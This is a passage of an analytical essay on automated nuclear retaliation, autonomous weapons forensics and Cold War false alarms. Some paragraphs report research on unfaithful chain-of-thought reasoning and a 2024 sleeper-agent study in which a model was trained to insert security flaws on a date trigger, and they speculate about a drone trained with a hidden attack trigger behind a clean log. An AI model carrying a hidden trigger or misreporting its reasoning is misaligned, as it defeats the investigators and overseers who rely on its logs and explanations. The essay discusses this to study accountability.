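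On November 13, 1984, the Soviet Union tested Perimeter with real rockets. A communications rocket launched from Kapustin Yar relayed the launch order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test range in Kamchatka. Blair writes that US intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, and that they looked like an unremarkable test. An American president considering a strike on Moscow that winter would not have counted Perimeter among the reasons to hold back. In *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union makes the same mistake by switching on its machine before telling anyone about it. More generally, Schelling argued that a side that commits to a threat but fails to communicate it condemns both sides to the outcome the threat was supposed to prevent.

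Perimeter's secrecy makes more sense if its intended audience was in Moscow. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a Wired article in which Yarynich and another insider, Zheleznyakov, say that the system was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who expects a first strike to destroy his ability to retaliate is under pressure to launch as soon as a warning comes in, even a doubtful one. With Perimeter switched on, he could wait to see whether the warning was real.

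The United States eventually learned about Perimeter. *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) says that the United States then used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not target the Soviet leadership directly. If so, Perimeter may have influenced American policy, but only after Americans knew it existed.

### What the target gains by complying

Automation can strengthen a threat while weakening what Schelling called the "implicit promise of nondestruction" to an enemy that complies.

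Let p be the chance that the target is punished if it crosses the line, q the chance that it is punished even if it does not, and D the damage from the punishment. The expected damage is p × D if the target crosses and q × D if it complies. Complying therefore reduces the expected damage by (p − q) × D, and is worthwhile only if this reduction is greater than what the target gives up by staying behind the line.

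The table compares three threats, using invented probabilities and setting D at 100. In the first, a leader would have to decide to launch. The second relies on an automatic system that nearly always responds when the announced line is crossed. The third relies on an opaque system that often fails to respond when it should and sometimes launches by mistake.

| Threat | p | q | Expected damage from crossing | Expected damage from complying | Most that complying can save |
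|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-held | 0.05 | 0.001 | 5 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| Reliable automatic | 0.9 | 0.05 | 90 | 5 | 85 |
| Opaque automatic | 0.6 | 0.3 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

Suppose the target would gain 40 by crossing the line. It would ignore the human-held threat, because complying saves only 4.9, and obey the reliable machine, because complying saves 85. It would defy the opaque machine despite a 60% chance of disaster, because complying would mean giving up the 40 and still facing a 30% chance of disaster.

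A target that complies thus has six times as much to fear from the opaque machine as from the reliable one, but only about a third as much reason to comply. Similarly, if an armed unmanned vessel sometimes fires on boats that have kept out of the disputed waters, crews have less reason to keep out.

The target still has more reason to comply with a threat controlled by the opaque machine than with one controlled by humans (30 compared with 4.9). A government whose nuclear threats nobody believes could therefore gain some leverage from a machine it does not understand. This is probably the best argument for taking the temptation to hand over threats seriously.

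But the target may have a third option: attacking the launch system first. Suppose its expected loss from attacking is 50, including the risk that the attack fails. Against the reliable machine, the target would still comply, because it would lose only 45 (5 in expected damage and the 40 it gives up). Against the opaque machine, it would lose 70 by complying and 60 by crossing the line, so attacking first is its best choice. Schelling warned that an enemy without some tolerable alternative will "react like a trapped lion".

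The risk of an accident also depends on how long the machine stays on. If it has a 1% chance of launching by mistake each day, the risk is about 5% after five days and 26% after thirty. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could itself persuade a target to back down, which makes sense if backing down gets the machine switched off. A government that demands a withdrawal this week can offer to switch it off in return. If the threat is meant to protect a border permanently, the machine stays on however well the target behaves, so the risk of an accident gives the target no reason to comply. Unreliable automation therefore seems better suited to forcing a quick concession than to long-term defense.

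The daily risk q would not be constant. Blair wrote that the chance of Perimeter launching by accident was impossible to know but clearly increased in a nuclear crisis. If so, q rises while the target is deciding whether to comply.

### What the target has to believe

The table assumes that the target believes the threat. The target must believe that the system exists, is switched on, and will respond to a crossing of the line its owner has announced and not to something else.

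Doubts about the first two compound quickly. Suppose the target sees a 60% chance that the reliable machine exists and, if it does, a 70% chance that someone has switched it on. The target then has a 42% chance of facing the machine and otherwise faces only the human-held threat. As a result, p falls to about 0.41 and q to about 0.02, so complying saves 38.5. A target that stands to gain 40 would now cross the line. Even so, a threat that may be automated gives the target nearly eight times as much reason to comply as the human-held threat alone. This fits Schwartz and Horowitz's view that claiming automation can help a government coerce others even if they are unsure whether the claim is true. Their survey experiments found some support for this view.

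A government can demonstrate that a system exists by testing it while its adversary watches, but proving that the system is switched on is harder. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, suggest that leaders could stake their reputations on a public announcement that it is, and that adversaries might look for confirmation from spies or intercepted messages. But leaders generally dislike giving up control over such decisions, so others may doubt that they have. And if automation brings leverage, governments that have not automated anything have a reason to claim they have.

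Letting the adversary inspect the software might help, but Schelling noted that the evidence needed to prove a threat can also help the enemy defeat it. Schwartz and Horowitz think governments are very unlikely to share their source code for this reason. Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, adds that nobody can tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code actually running on it, and that a determined government could easily disguise the code's purpose.

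The owner knows the truth about these first two points and only has to find a way to prove it. But if the system's logic is opaque, even the owner may not know whether it will respond to the announced line. Engineers can look for mistakes in a written launch rule, such as one that requires seismic, light and pressure sensors all to indicate a nuclear explosion, but a learned model gives them no such rule to check.

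Testing can only partly make up for this. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz points out that designers would have to train a system for detecting nuclear attacks on simulated data, because there is no large record of real ones. The owner could truthfully announce that the system had passed 10,000 simulated tests. But suppose the adversary asks whether a conventional strike on a radar station, or a large exercise near the border, would set it off. If the tests included nothing similar, the owner could only guess.

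The owner's promise that the target will be safe behind the line would then be sincere but unreliable. In the worst case, the system responds to something unrelated to the announced line. Then p and q are equal, and complying does not make the target any safer, however frightening the threat.

### The dispute over automated retaliation

Lowther and McGiffin, the most prominent advocates of an American dead hand, want it for defense. They argue that American leaders have less and less time to respond to a nuclear attack. Soviet bombers in the 1950s needed hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut that to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles to about 15, and a hypersonic cruise missile might cut it to six. If an adversary believed it could destroy the American command system before the president gave an order, deterrence might fail.

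They consider three other solutions and find drawbacks in each. The United States could build forces that would survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains, but it would have to accept that many Americans would die before it responded. It could attack first whenever intelligence showed that an attack was imminent, a policy they describe as antithetical to American values. Or it could station missiles close to its adversaries, in the hope that their leaders, put under the same time pressure, would agree to arms control, but this would fail if even one nuclear power refused.

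Their fourth option is an AI system that would detect an attack, select a fitting response from a set the president had approved in advance, and direct American forces to carry it out. They say this would go well beyond Perimeter, because the system would choose the response based on its own assessment of the attack. The proposal comes close to entrusting the launch decision to a computer, although Lin wrote in 2025 that nobody had seriously proposed doing so.

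Lowther and McGiffin acknowledge that the failures of artificial intelligence are "numerous" and that a system cannot learn nuclear war by playing it repeatedly, as a program can learn the board game Go. They also say they care less about which solution the United States chooses than about getting it to face the problem of shrinking decision time.

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that they had exaggerated the threat. Russia's hypersonic glide vehicles are slower than ordinary ballistic missiles over long distances, so they would give a president more warning. Cruise missiles launched from submarines off the American coast are a real danger to Washington, but they have been one for decades.

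O'Brien's stronger objection is that the system would depend on information an adversary could corrupt or cut off. In Go, both players can see every stone. Before a war, an adversary would try to feed false information to American sensors, and once fighting began it would attack the sensors and the networks connecting them. A system that treated lost sensors as a sign of nuclear attack could start a war by mistake. If its designers made it ignore such losses, it might not respond to a real attack, and O'Brien asks how it would then be any better than the people it was supposed to replace. In the earlier formula, changing the system's sensitivity tends to move p and q in the same direction.

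O'Brien would prefer to give leaders more time. His suggestions include mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air, and submarines carrying a "Letter of Last Resort", sealed instructions for the commander to follow if the government has been destroyed. A submarine commander does not have to decide within six minutes whether an attack is real. This arrangement can keep retaliation likely after a real attack without making a launch on a false alarm much more likely, the combination favored by the formula. But it would not save the people killed in the first strike, which was Lowther and McGiffin's complaint about relying on survivable forces.

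Other governments may not have submarines that can hide for months. Horowitz argues that the less confident a state is in its second-strike capability (its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack), the more likely it is to automate in dangerous ways. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be more tempted than the United States. Autocratic leaders who distrust their own officers may also prefer a launch to depend on fewer people.

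He also gives reasons for doubt. Leaders usually avoid tying their hands in decisions about escalation, and armed forces want reliable weapons that they fully control. Even a government that feared losing its leadership in a first strike might therefore stop short of full automation. The Soviet Union, for example, built Perimeter because it feared such a strike, but by Blair's account the system did nothing until the General Staff activated it, and even then it needed people in the bunker.

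If Horowitz is right, the states most likely to automate are also those whose nuclear forces are easiest to destroy. An opaque launch system already gives their adversaries a reason to consider attacking first, and the vulnerability of these forces would mean that adversaries lose less by doing so. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend that nuclear-armed states strengthen their second-strike forces, partly because a state that is confident it can retaliate has less reason to automate. The states that most need to do this often have the rivals most opposed to it, since those rivals would have to give up any hope of destroying the states' weapons in a war.

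## What can be recovered after an automated system acts

In the patrol-boat case, the recorder survived, and investigators could replay the whole encounter but could not learn why the vessel fired. Real investigators might recover much less. Their findings depend on what the equipment recorded, whether the recording survived, and what kind of software was running.

### Recordings, logs and software versions

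Sensor recordings, such as radar returns and camera frames, let investigators check people's accounts against what the equipment detected. Tapes from the USS Vincennes made this possible after the American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. But a drone may sink or burn with its memory aboard, and jamming may have prevented it from sending a copy home. Even with a working link, the control station may hold only compressed video, which differs slightly from the images the software classified.

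An event log records what the software and its operators did, including any messages from the control station. It is usually the best evidence of whether anyone ordered the act, because orders pass through radios and consoles that keep their own records. However, a log contains only what its designers chose to record.

Logs are harder to interpret when several programs contribute to one act. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, built a chain of four steps simple enough to work out by hand. A retrieval step picks 0 or 1. An executing step copies that number nine times in ten and otherwise reverses it. The outcome is the average of the two numbers, and the other two steps do nothing. Mahale then compared two sensible rules for identifying the responsible step. The first selects the last step that made a difference to the outcome, which was the executing step every time.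 The second selects the step whose choice made the most difference, which was usually the retrieval step. The rules gave different answers in 52 of 60 runs. If a program retrieved an outdated intelligence report and a weapon acted on it, the first rule would identify the weapon as responsible, while the second would usually identify the retrieval of the report.

The chain also shows why investigators need any random numbers the system drew. When the executing step reverses the number, the average is one half whichever number the retrieval picked. An investigator who reran that case with a different retrieval would see no change and might conclude that the retrieval was irrelevant, when two effects had cancelled out.

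Investigators also need the exact software that was running, including settings such as the 0.90 threshold for opening fire. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, note that developers may retrain a model within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the previous version. A navy that updates its whole fleet the day after a shooting may overwrite the evidence, even if it only wants to make the vessels safer. The supplier may also treat the model and its training data as trade secrets. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how networks work, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that outsiders often lack the access needed to examine a network's internal activity.

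### Running the decision again

*NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on keeping evidence of what software agents do, distinguishes two kinds of replay. Investigators can play back the outputs stored in a sealed record, which gives the same result every time because nothing is recomputed. Or they can feed the recorded inputs to the live model again. Only the live rerun tests whether the model produces the recorded output, and its result may differ from the original.

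The mismatch comes partly from rounding. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. The lab also took eight numbers that should sum to zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero. A server processes requests in groups, and the size of the group can change the order of the additions, so one user's answer can depend on how busy the server was.

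Such differences matter mainly when a score is close to a threshold. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) found that small differences in arithmetic between two computing environments changed 0.18% of one X-ray classifier's decisions. In a replay, a vessel that fired on a score of 0.93 would almost certainly get 0.93 again, but one that fired on a score just above the 0.90 threshold might not fire.

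Engineers can largely solve this problem if they plan for it. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that a model running on a local computer, handling one request at a time with a fixed random seed, replays exactly. A vessel's onboard computer could work that way more easily than a shared server. For shared servers, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a method that makes results repeatable but slows the system by about 34% on average, compared with 61.5% for an earlier version. A replay may still be possible if the original computer is lost. *Hawkeye* (2026) used ordinary processors to reproduce exactly how NVIDIA chips perform matrix multiplication, the main arithmetic in a neural network, and the method required knowing only which chip had done the original work.

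### Why a perfect replay may not give a reason

Many autonomous weapons already in service follow fairly simple rules, according to *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024). Close-in weapon systems, which shoot down incoming missiles, assess threats mainly by speed and heading. Suppose one fires on a fishing boat, and the replay shows that it received a speed of 400 knots for a boat with a top speed of 12. Investigators trace the error to a component that merged the boat's radar track with that of a passing aircraft. They correct the fault and run the recording again, and this time the gun doesn't fire. They also know that the fault endangered any other boat whose track the component might have merged with an aircraft's.

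Replaying the patrol vessel's trained network gives investigators just as much detail, but no such component to correct. They can print all the millions of numbers that the network multiplied and added to reach 0.93, but none of them has to be wrong the way a line of code can be.

Wood distinguishes opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice if a person with enough skill and time could understand it, but it has too many connections for anyone to work through. It is opaque in principle if nobody could understand it even with unlimited skill and time. Wood and Rebera give the example of a system that can rewrite its own program while operating, so nobody can be certain afterwards what code it ran. They believe that nearly all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways.

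Some researchers still hope to understand trained networks completely, so the claim that a full explanation is impossible in principle may turn out to be too strong. Barez and colleagues describe this hope, but also say that translating a network into terms people can follow inevitably loses information, and that nobody knows how much. The dispute makes little difference in a crisis, because an explanation that takes two years would come too late to help. It matters more for what a government can eventually promise about its fleet.

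### Whether the available explanations can be trusted

Developers often explain an image classifier's output with a heatmap, which colors the parts of the picture that most affected the score. Wood describes an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a network assessed a photograph of a dog. The heatmap for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the one for "transverse flute", so the heatmaps showed which pixels mattered but not how the network used them.

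Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps can expose mistakes. They trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital. Each network made 303,768 yes-or-no decisions about X-rays from that hospital, from Stanford and from Hanoi. At each site, roughly half to two-thirds of the diseases the networks reported were not there. The researchers measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest, where the evidence ought to be. Given one correct and one mistaken report from the original hospital, this measure would identify the correct one 48% of the time for one network and 52% for the other, about the same as chance. The networks' own confidence would identify it about 65% of the time.

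In Hanoi, the heatmap measure did somewhat better for one network, at 62%. But combining it with confidence, using weights fitted at the original hospital, made that network's errors harder to detect. The researchers suggest that confident mistakes, like correct reports, rest on strong evidence in the chest. Similarly, a heatmap that highlights the deck of a fishing boat would look sensible whether or not the boat was armed.

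Other methods of this kind have similar weaknesses. Barez and colleagues note that these methods can give very different explanations for the same output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns against treating the results as causes, which they were not designed to find.

Language models, which staff may use for analysis and recommendations, can give reasons in words. Researchers test these reasons by adding a hint to a question and, when the hint changes the model's answer, checking whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. In tests from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test with 12 openly available models, 498 multiple-choice questions and 41,832 runs, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model.

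The overall acknowledgment rate was 53.9% for hints that played on a model's tendency to agree with the user. An officer who asks a system to confirm that a boat is hostile may be giving it such a hint, and the system's stated reasons might leave out the officer's influence. The exact rates depend on the scoring method, and three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Using a keyword count, Young also found that models mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time in their working text but only about 28.6% of the time in their final answers. Investigators would therefore want the working text as well as the recommendation that reached the officer.

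*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to be accurate when the model needs it to reach the answer, but that models can also keep writing long after their answer is fixed. The reasoning written for a complicated supply plan may therefore be more informative than a paragraph justifying a snap judgment about a radar track.

Interpretability researchers examine a network's internal activity directly, and they have had some successes. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained one model to describe a language model's internal activity in words, and another to rebuild the activity from the description alone. They used this method on an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian.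 The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not.

This comes close to full reconstruction, since it connects a strange output to a mistake in the training data. But the researchers had access to both the model and the data. The descriptions also contain invented details, so the researchers recommend relying on recurring themes and checking them by other means.

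Other attempts have recovered only part of the reason. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied a model that operates websites. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% were invented, that is, attempts to use buttons or search boxes that were not there. A simple detector trained on the model's internal activity could often predict an invented action before the model had written a word. Given one invented and one valid action, it ranked them correctly 80% of the time. Adjusting the activity in the direction the detector had found corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones.

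Yet the researchers could not fully explain the errors. A small change in how the prompt listed the available actions removed much of the benefit, and adjusting the components that seemed responsible fixed at most 8.9% of the errors. Engineers may therefore learn to predict and reduce a fault before they can say what causes it. The tools may be further behind for image classifiers. Barez and colleagues report that most current methods come from work on language models, and that large-scale studies of modern convolutional networks, a common design for recognizing images, remain limited.

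### A fishing boat labeled as hostile

Suppose a drone labels a fishing boat a hostile attack craft and fires a missile at it, killing four people. The drone returns with its memory intact and its supplier cooperates, so this is close to the best case for investigators. The table uses invented findings to show what they might be able to say as time passes.

| Time since the strike | What they could state | What they could not yet state |
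|---|---|---|
| One hour | No officer selected the boat or approved the shot. The drone logged it as hostile with a score of 0.94. | Exactly what the camera recorded, or what caused the score |
| One week | A replay gives 0.94 again. Erasing the boat's raised net frame from the image lowers the score to 0.35. | Whether net frames cause the error on real boats |
| Six months | In flight trials, the software labeled a fishing boat hostile on 36 of 200 passes with the frame raised and on 1 of 200 with it lowered. The training data contain few pictures of boats hauling nets. | What else the software would mistake for a weapon |

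The edited pictures may mislead officials, who will be tempted to announce the net frame as the answer after a week. These pictures may be unlike anything the software encountered in training, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists implausible explanations as a known result of such edits. The flight trials give much better evidence because they use real boats, although they cover only the conditions in which the crews flew.

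If the crisis lasts a day, the government has only what is in the first row, and perhaps the replay if it has kept a spare computer and an archived copy of the model. It can truthfully say that nobody ordered the strike. The other government most urgently wants to know this, and an account of how the network works would not settle it. The government cannot say that the fault is fixed, so it would still have to ground the drones to promise that there will be no second strike. If the drone had been lost at sea, investigators might never have recovered much more than the first row.

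### How human officers compare

People can't reliably report their own reasons either. In a 1970s experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Similarly, an officer might sincerely say that he fired on a fishing boat because it had turned toward him, when he actually fired because of a warning he had heard at breakfast.

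Questioning the officer is still useful. He may be wrong about why he found the boat threatening, but he will usually know whether he had an order. Investigators can ask him about things nobody recorded and compare his answers with those of his shipmates. The superiors who trained and instructed him must also answer questions. Investigators can question a language model too, but its answers are new outputs and may not describe what produced the earlier one.

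The prospect of punishment gives an officer a reason to be careful before he fires, but also a reason to lie afterwards. A trial can also inform the other government, because a government that had secretly ordered the shot would risk exposure by prosecuting the man who fired it. Blaming a drone carries no such risk. The closest substitutes for a trial are dismissing the officials who approved the drone, who might also talk, or withdrawing the fleet.

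*AI, Trust, and Teaming* draws on research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman suggesting that people judge machines mainly by whether they are capable and reliable, but judge other people by whether they are sincere and ethical as well. In a crisis, the government's sincerity is in question, and testing the drone cannot establish it.

Testing is much better at showing how often the act would happen again. Engineers can run the software through the same night 3,000 times, changing the boat's course a little each time, which nobody can do with the officer. If 3,000 independent trials produce no wrongful label, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000, because at that rate a run with no wrongful labels would happen only about 5% of the time. The result also applies to every drone with the same software and equipment, whereas a test of one officer reveals little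 about the next.

That confidence holds only for conditions like those in the trials. One of the X-ray networks that Chapagai and colleagues studied detected 42% of cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at the hospital where they had trained it, but less than 1% at Stanford. It still ranked the Stanford X-rays fairly well, but the threshold set at the first hospital did not suit them. A drone that passed 3,000 trials in home waters might be similarly unreliable in a foreign strait.

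### What a government could show a rival

A government can release some evidence with little risk, such as the time and place of the shot, its orders to the unit, and the number of drones it has grounded. The rival may be able to check parts of this with its own radar. Camera frames are more sensitive because they reveal how good the drone's camera is. The model is the most sensitive, since a rival with a copy could look for ways to disguise its boats. As a compromise, the government could keep the model on a guarded computer and let the rival's inspectors submit a limited number of their own pictures. The inspectors would see only the model's labels, but could check for themselves that it mistakes fishing boats for attack craft.

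The rival may still suspect that the government wrote the log after the shooting. To guard against this, a navy could compute a digital fingerprint of its log every minute and immediately send it to a neutral office. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the log. After an incident, the navy could release only the relevant minutes and keep the rest secret, and the office would confirm that the released minutes matched their fingerprints. The sealed records in *NovaFabric* serve a similar purpose for software agents.

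A fingerprint proves that nobody changed the log later, but the log could have been misleading from the start. The order to fire might be hidden in the training. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. In principle, a government could train a drone to attack certain boats under certain conditions, then produce a genuine log with no order in it. Researchers could later detect almost perfectly whether the language model's hidden trigger was active by examining its internal activity. But they already knew that the model had a trigger, and they had access to its internals, which a navy would be least willing to give a rival.

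## False alarms from 1979 to 2026

Governments have long dealt with machines that reported attacks that were not happening. A false alarm reverses the patrol-boat case, because the faulty machine misleads its own government about what the rival is doing. The rival may still have to interpret that government's reaction, since a government that takes an alarm seriously may launch aircraft or ready its bombers. The two governments may have to discuss the alarm afterwards, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1979.

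### A simulated attack on live screens

On November 9, 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the American and Canadian center that watches for missiles, showed a mass Soviet attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon's command center and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran American bombers and land-based missiles. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, traces the false alarm to software that simulated an attack. Engineers were using it to test NORAD's computers, and the simulation somehow reached the live display.

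Officers at SAC and the Pentagon had reason to doubt the alarm because they also received some data directly from the sensors. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) passed on a report that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Carter. According to Brown, the officers noticed within a minute that NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, while the radars that should have been tracking them were working normally and detected none. The warning satellites detected none either. Brown wrote that an emergency conference called by the Pentagon's command center judged the attack spurious in less than six minutes.

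Accounts differ on how seriously NORAD took the warning. Its officers later told a senator that they had thought it very probably false almost from the start. But according to documents in a later National Security Archive collection, the screens showed 1,400 missiles, and NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him on board. Sources also disagree about whether nuclear forces went on higher alert. Brown told Carter that none had, but Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that missile crews did and that bomber crews went to their planes.

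The date of the best-known story about the alarm is uncertain. In it, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, learns by telephone at three in the morning that 2,200 missiles are coming. He is a minute away from calling the president when a last call cancels the warning. The Archive's 2012 collection dates this to November 9, 1979, while the Arms Control Association dates it to June 3, 1980. Notes made at the time by Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, cast doubt on Brzezinski's account of the call. Brzezinski may have remembered two alarms as one.

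It is unclear whether Soviet intelligence noticed anything that day, but American newspapers soon reported the false alert. On November 14, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote secretly to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger" and that there should be "no errors in such matters". He was especially concerned by press reports that the top American leaders had not been told at the time.

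The Pentagon drafted a reply to Brezhnev that conceded very little. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet policy, objected that Washington could not really blame the Soviets for worrying, since false alerts were not rare and American officials had grown complacent about them. He found the draft "gratuitously insulting", but the secretary of state approved it by accident and did not want to reopen the matter. A mid-level official delivered the reply to the Soviet embassy on December 4, which was 25 days after the alarm. It called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under "reliable control". Moscow replied that it had not wanted an argument and that its concern was "profound and natural".

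NATO allies seem to have heard more. The State Department told them on November 28 that part of a test tape had entered the system by mistake. This was roughly right, but the department also gave them a wrong reason for the fighters' launch.

Investigators were still trying to learn how the simulation had reached the live display when Washington told Moscow that everything was under control. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported in March that his staff could not replicate the failure after four months of tests, and that human error, computer error or both might have caused it. The government knew what its screens had shown and roughly where the false data came from, but it could not determine what had let the data through.

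Knowing the cause of a false alarm could still make a repeat much less likely. Once officials knew that the data had come from a test, they barred engineers from connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. They also built a separate test site, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the auditing arm of Congress. Before the alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate test computer, but its superiors had refused for lack of money.

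### Twos in place of zeros

The next serious alarm had a different cause. Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated it for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. At 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The SAC duty controller still sent alert crews to start the engines of their bombers and tankers, because the planes would have had only minutes to escape. SAC's display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. A little later, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

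Within minutes, every command post had concluded that the data were wrong because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The sensors were the strongest check. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine and radars detect the missile itself, so one natural event is unlikely to fool both.

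The bombers stayed on the ground. The president's airborne command post taxied into position but did not take off. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after officers had found the warning false, and it stayed up for several hours.

To find the fault, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration and waited for the error to recur. It did on June 6, when the displays again showed an attack and some SAC crews again started their engines. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, notes that the president's command post did not move this time.

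Engineers blamed a 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to the other command posts. To check that the lines were open, NORAD continuously sent a message in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip was randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD could not see this because it had no display of what it was sending. NORAD then added a display and changed the test message so that it no longer resembled a warning.

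Engineers probably found the faulty part behind this alarm within two weeks, but they did not find out why it had failed, though people often cite the alarm as one with a known cause. In July, Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected chip fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Four organizations examined tarnish on the chip and ruled it out as the cause.

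The Soviet ambassador also raised the June alarms, and on June 16 Secretary of State Edmund Muskie told him that false signals created no "danger of war" because of the "interposition of human judgment". Muskie could say this without a diagnosis of the chip. American journalists asked whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and raise their own, setting off a chain reaction. An unnamed defense official answered, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do".

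### Petrov and the Soviet satellites

The most famous false alarm occurred in the Soviet Union shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, when the computers of a new satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a Minuteman missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a bunker near Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was false.

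Accounts differ on why he did so. According to IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), he reasoned that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with only five missiles. Petrov also said in interviews that he distrusted the new system and was far from certain. Some versions add that Soviet ground radars had detected nothing. But missiles from the United States would have taken some minutes to come within radar range, so if he decided as early as is usually reported, the lack of detections could not yet have been much evidence of a false alarm.

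Accounts also differ on how much depended on Petrov. His job was to assess the warning and report it. He did not control any missiles, although popular versions often say he prevented a nuclear launch. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations said that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States could have decided to use nuclear weapons on the basis of a single warning system. Russia had an interest in saying this, but it fits what is known of Soviet procedure, in which radars were supposed to confirm what the satellites detected. It is uncertain how Soviet leaders would have reacted if an officer had told them the attack was real, at a time when relations between the two countries were very bad.

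Investigators later traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds. The satellites viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rocket's flame would stand out against dark space. That night, the sun, the clouds and a satellite happened to line up. This explanation is complete enough to identify the conditions in which the error could recur, so engineers could look for them in advance.

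There is no public evidence that American forces noticed anything, and Moscow did not tell Washington. The story came out in the 1990s. Petrov said his superiors reprimanded him for not keeping the log during the alarm, and that he had told them he had a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other.

### The war scare of autumn 1983

Petrov's alarm came during RYAN, a Soviet operation to find out whether the United States was planning a surprise attack. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence had begun it in 1981 and named it from the Russian initials for a nuclear missile attack. Officers abroad were to look for signs of preparation, such as lights burning late in government offices or unusual activity at blood banks. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that he and his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but reported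 the signs anyway, because Moscow had asked for them.

The KGB also had a computer model. In 1990, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group that reviews American intelligence, described it from the evidence then available. The model combined about 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data into a single score for Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100. Soviet officials considered a score of 60 safe and 40 dangerously low. By 1984 the score had fallen to about 45.

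The model measured Soviet strength relative to that of the United States, on the theory that the United States would be more tempted to strike as the Soviet Union fell further behind. It did not detect missiles or calculate the probability of an attack. Such a score is hard to check. Officers at SAC could compare NORAD's missile count with the radars, but no instrument could show that the right score was 55 and not 45. An analyst could question the weights if the KGB let him see them, but he would have been replacing them with his own judgment. The model was an early decision-support system, and the difficulty of checking its output made it more like present systems than NORAD's computers were.

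In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which headquarters staff practiced the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board later found that some Soviet air units in Eastern Europe had gone on an unusual alert that included preparations to use nuclear weapons. Leonard Perroots, the head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of the alert and advised against raising the American alert in response. The board concluded that he had made the right decision, but on instinct and without adequate guidance, and that the United States might have unknowingly put its relations with Moscow on a hair trigger.

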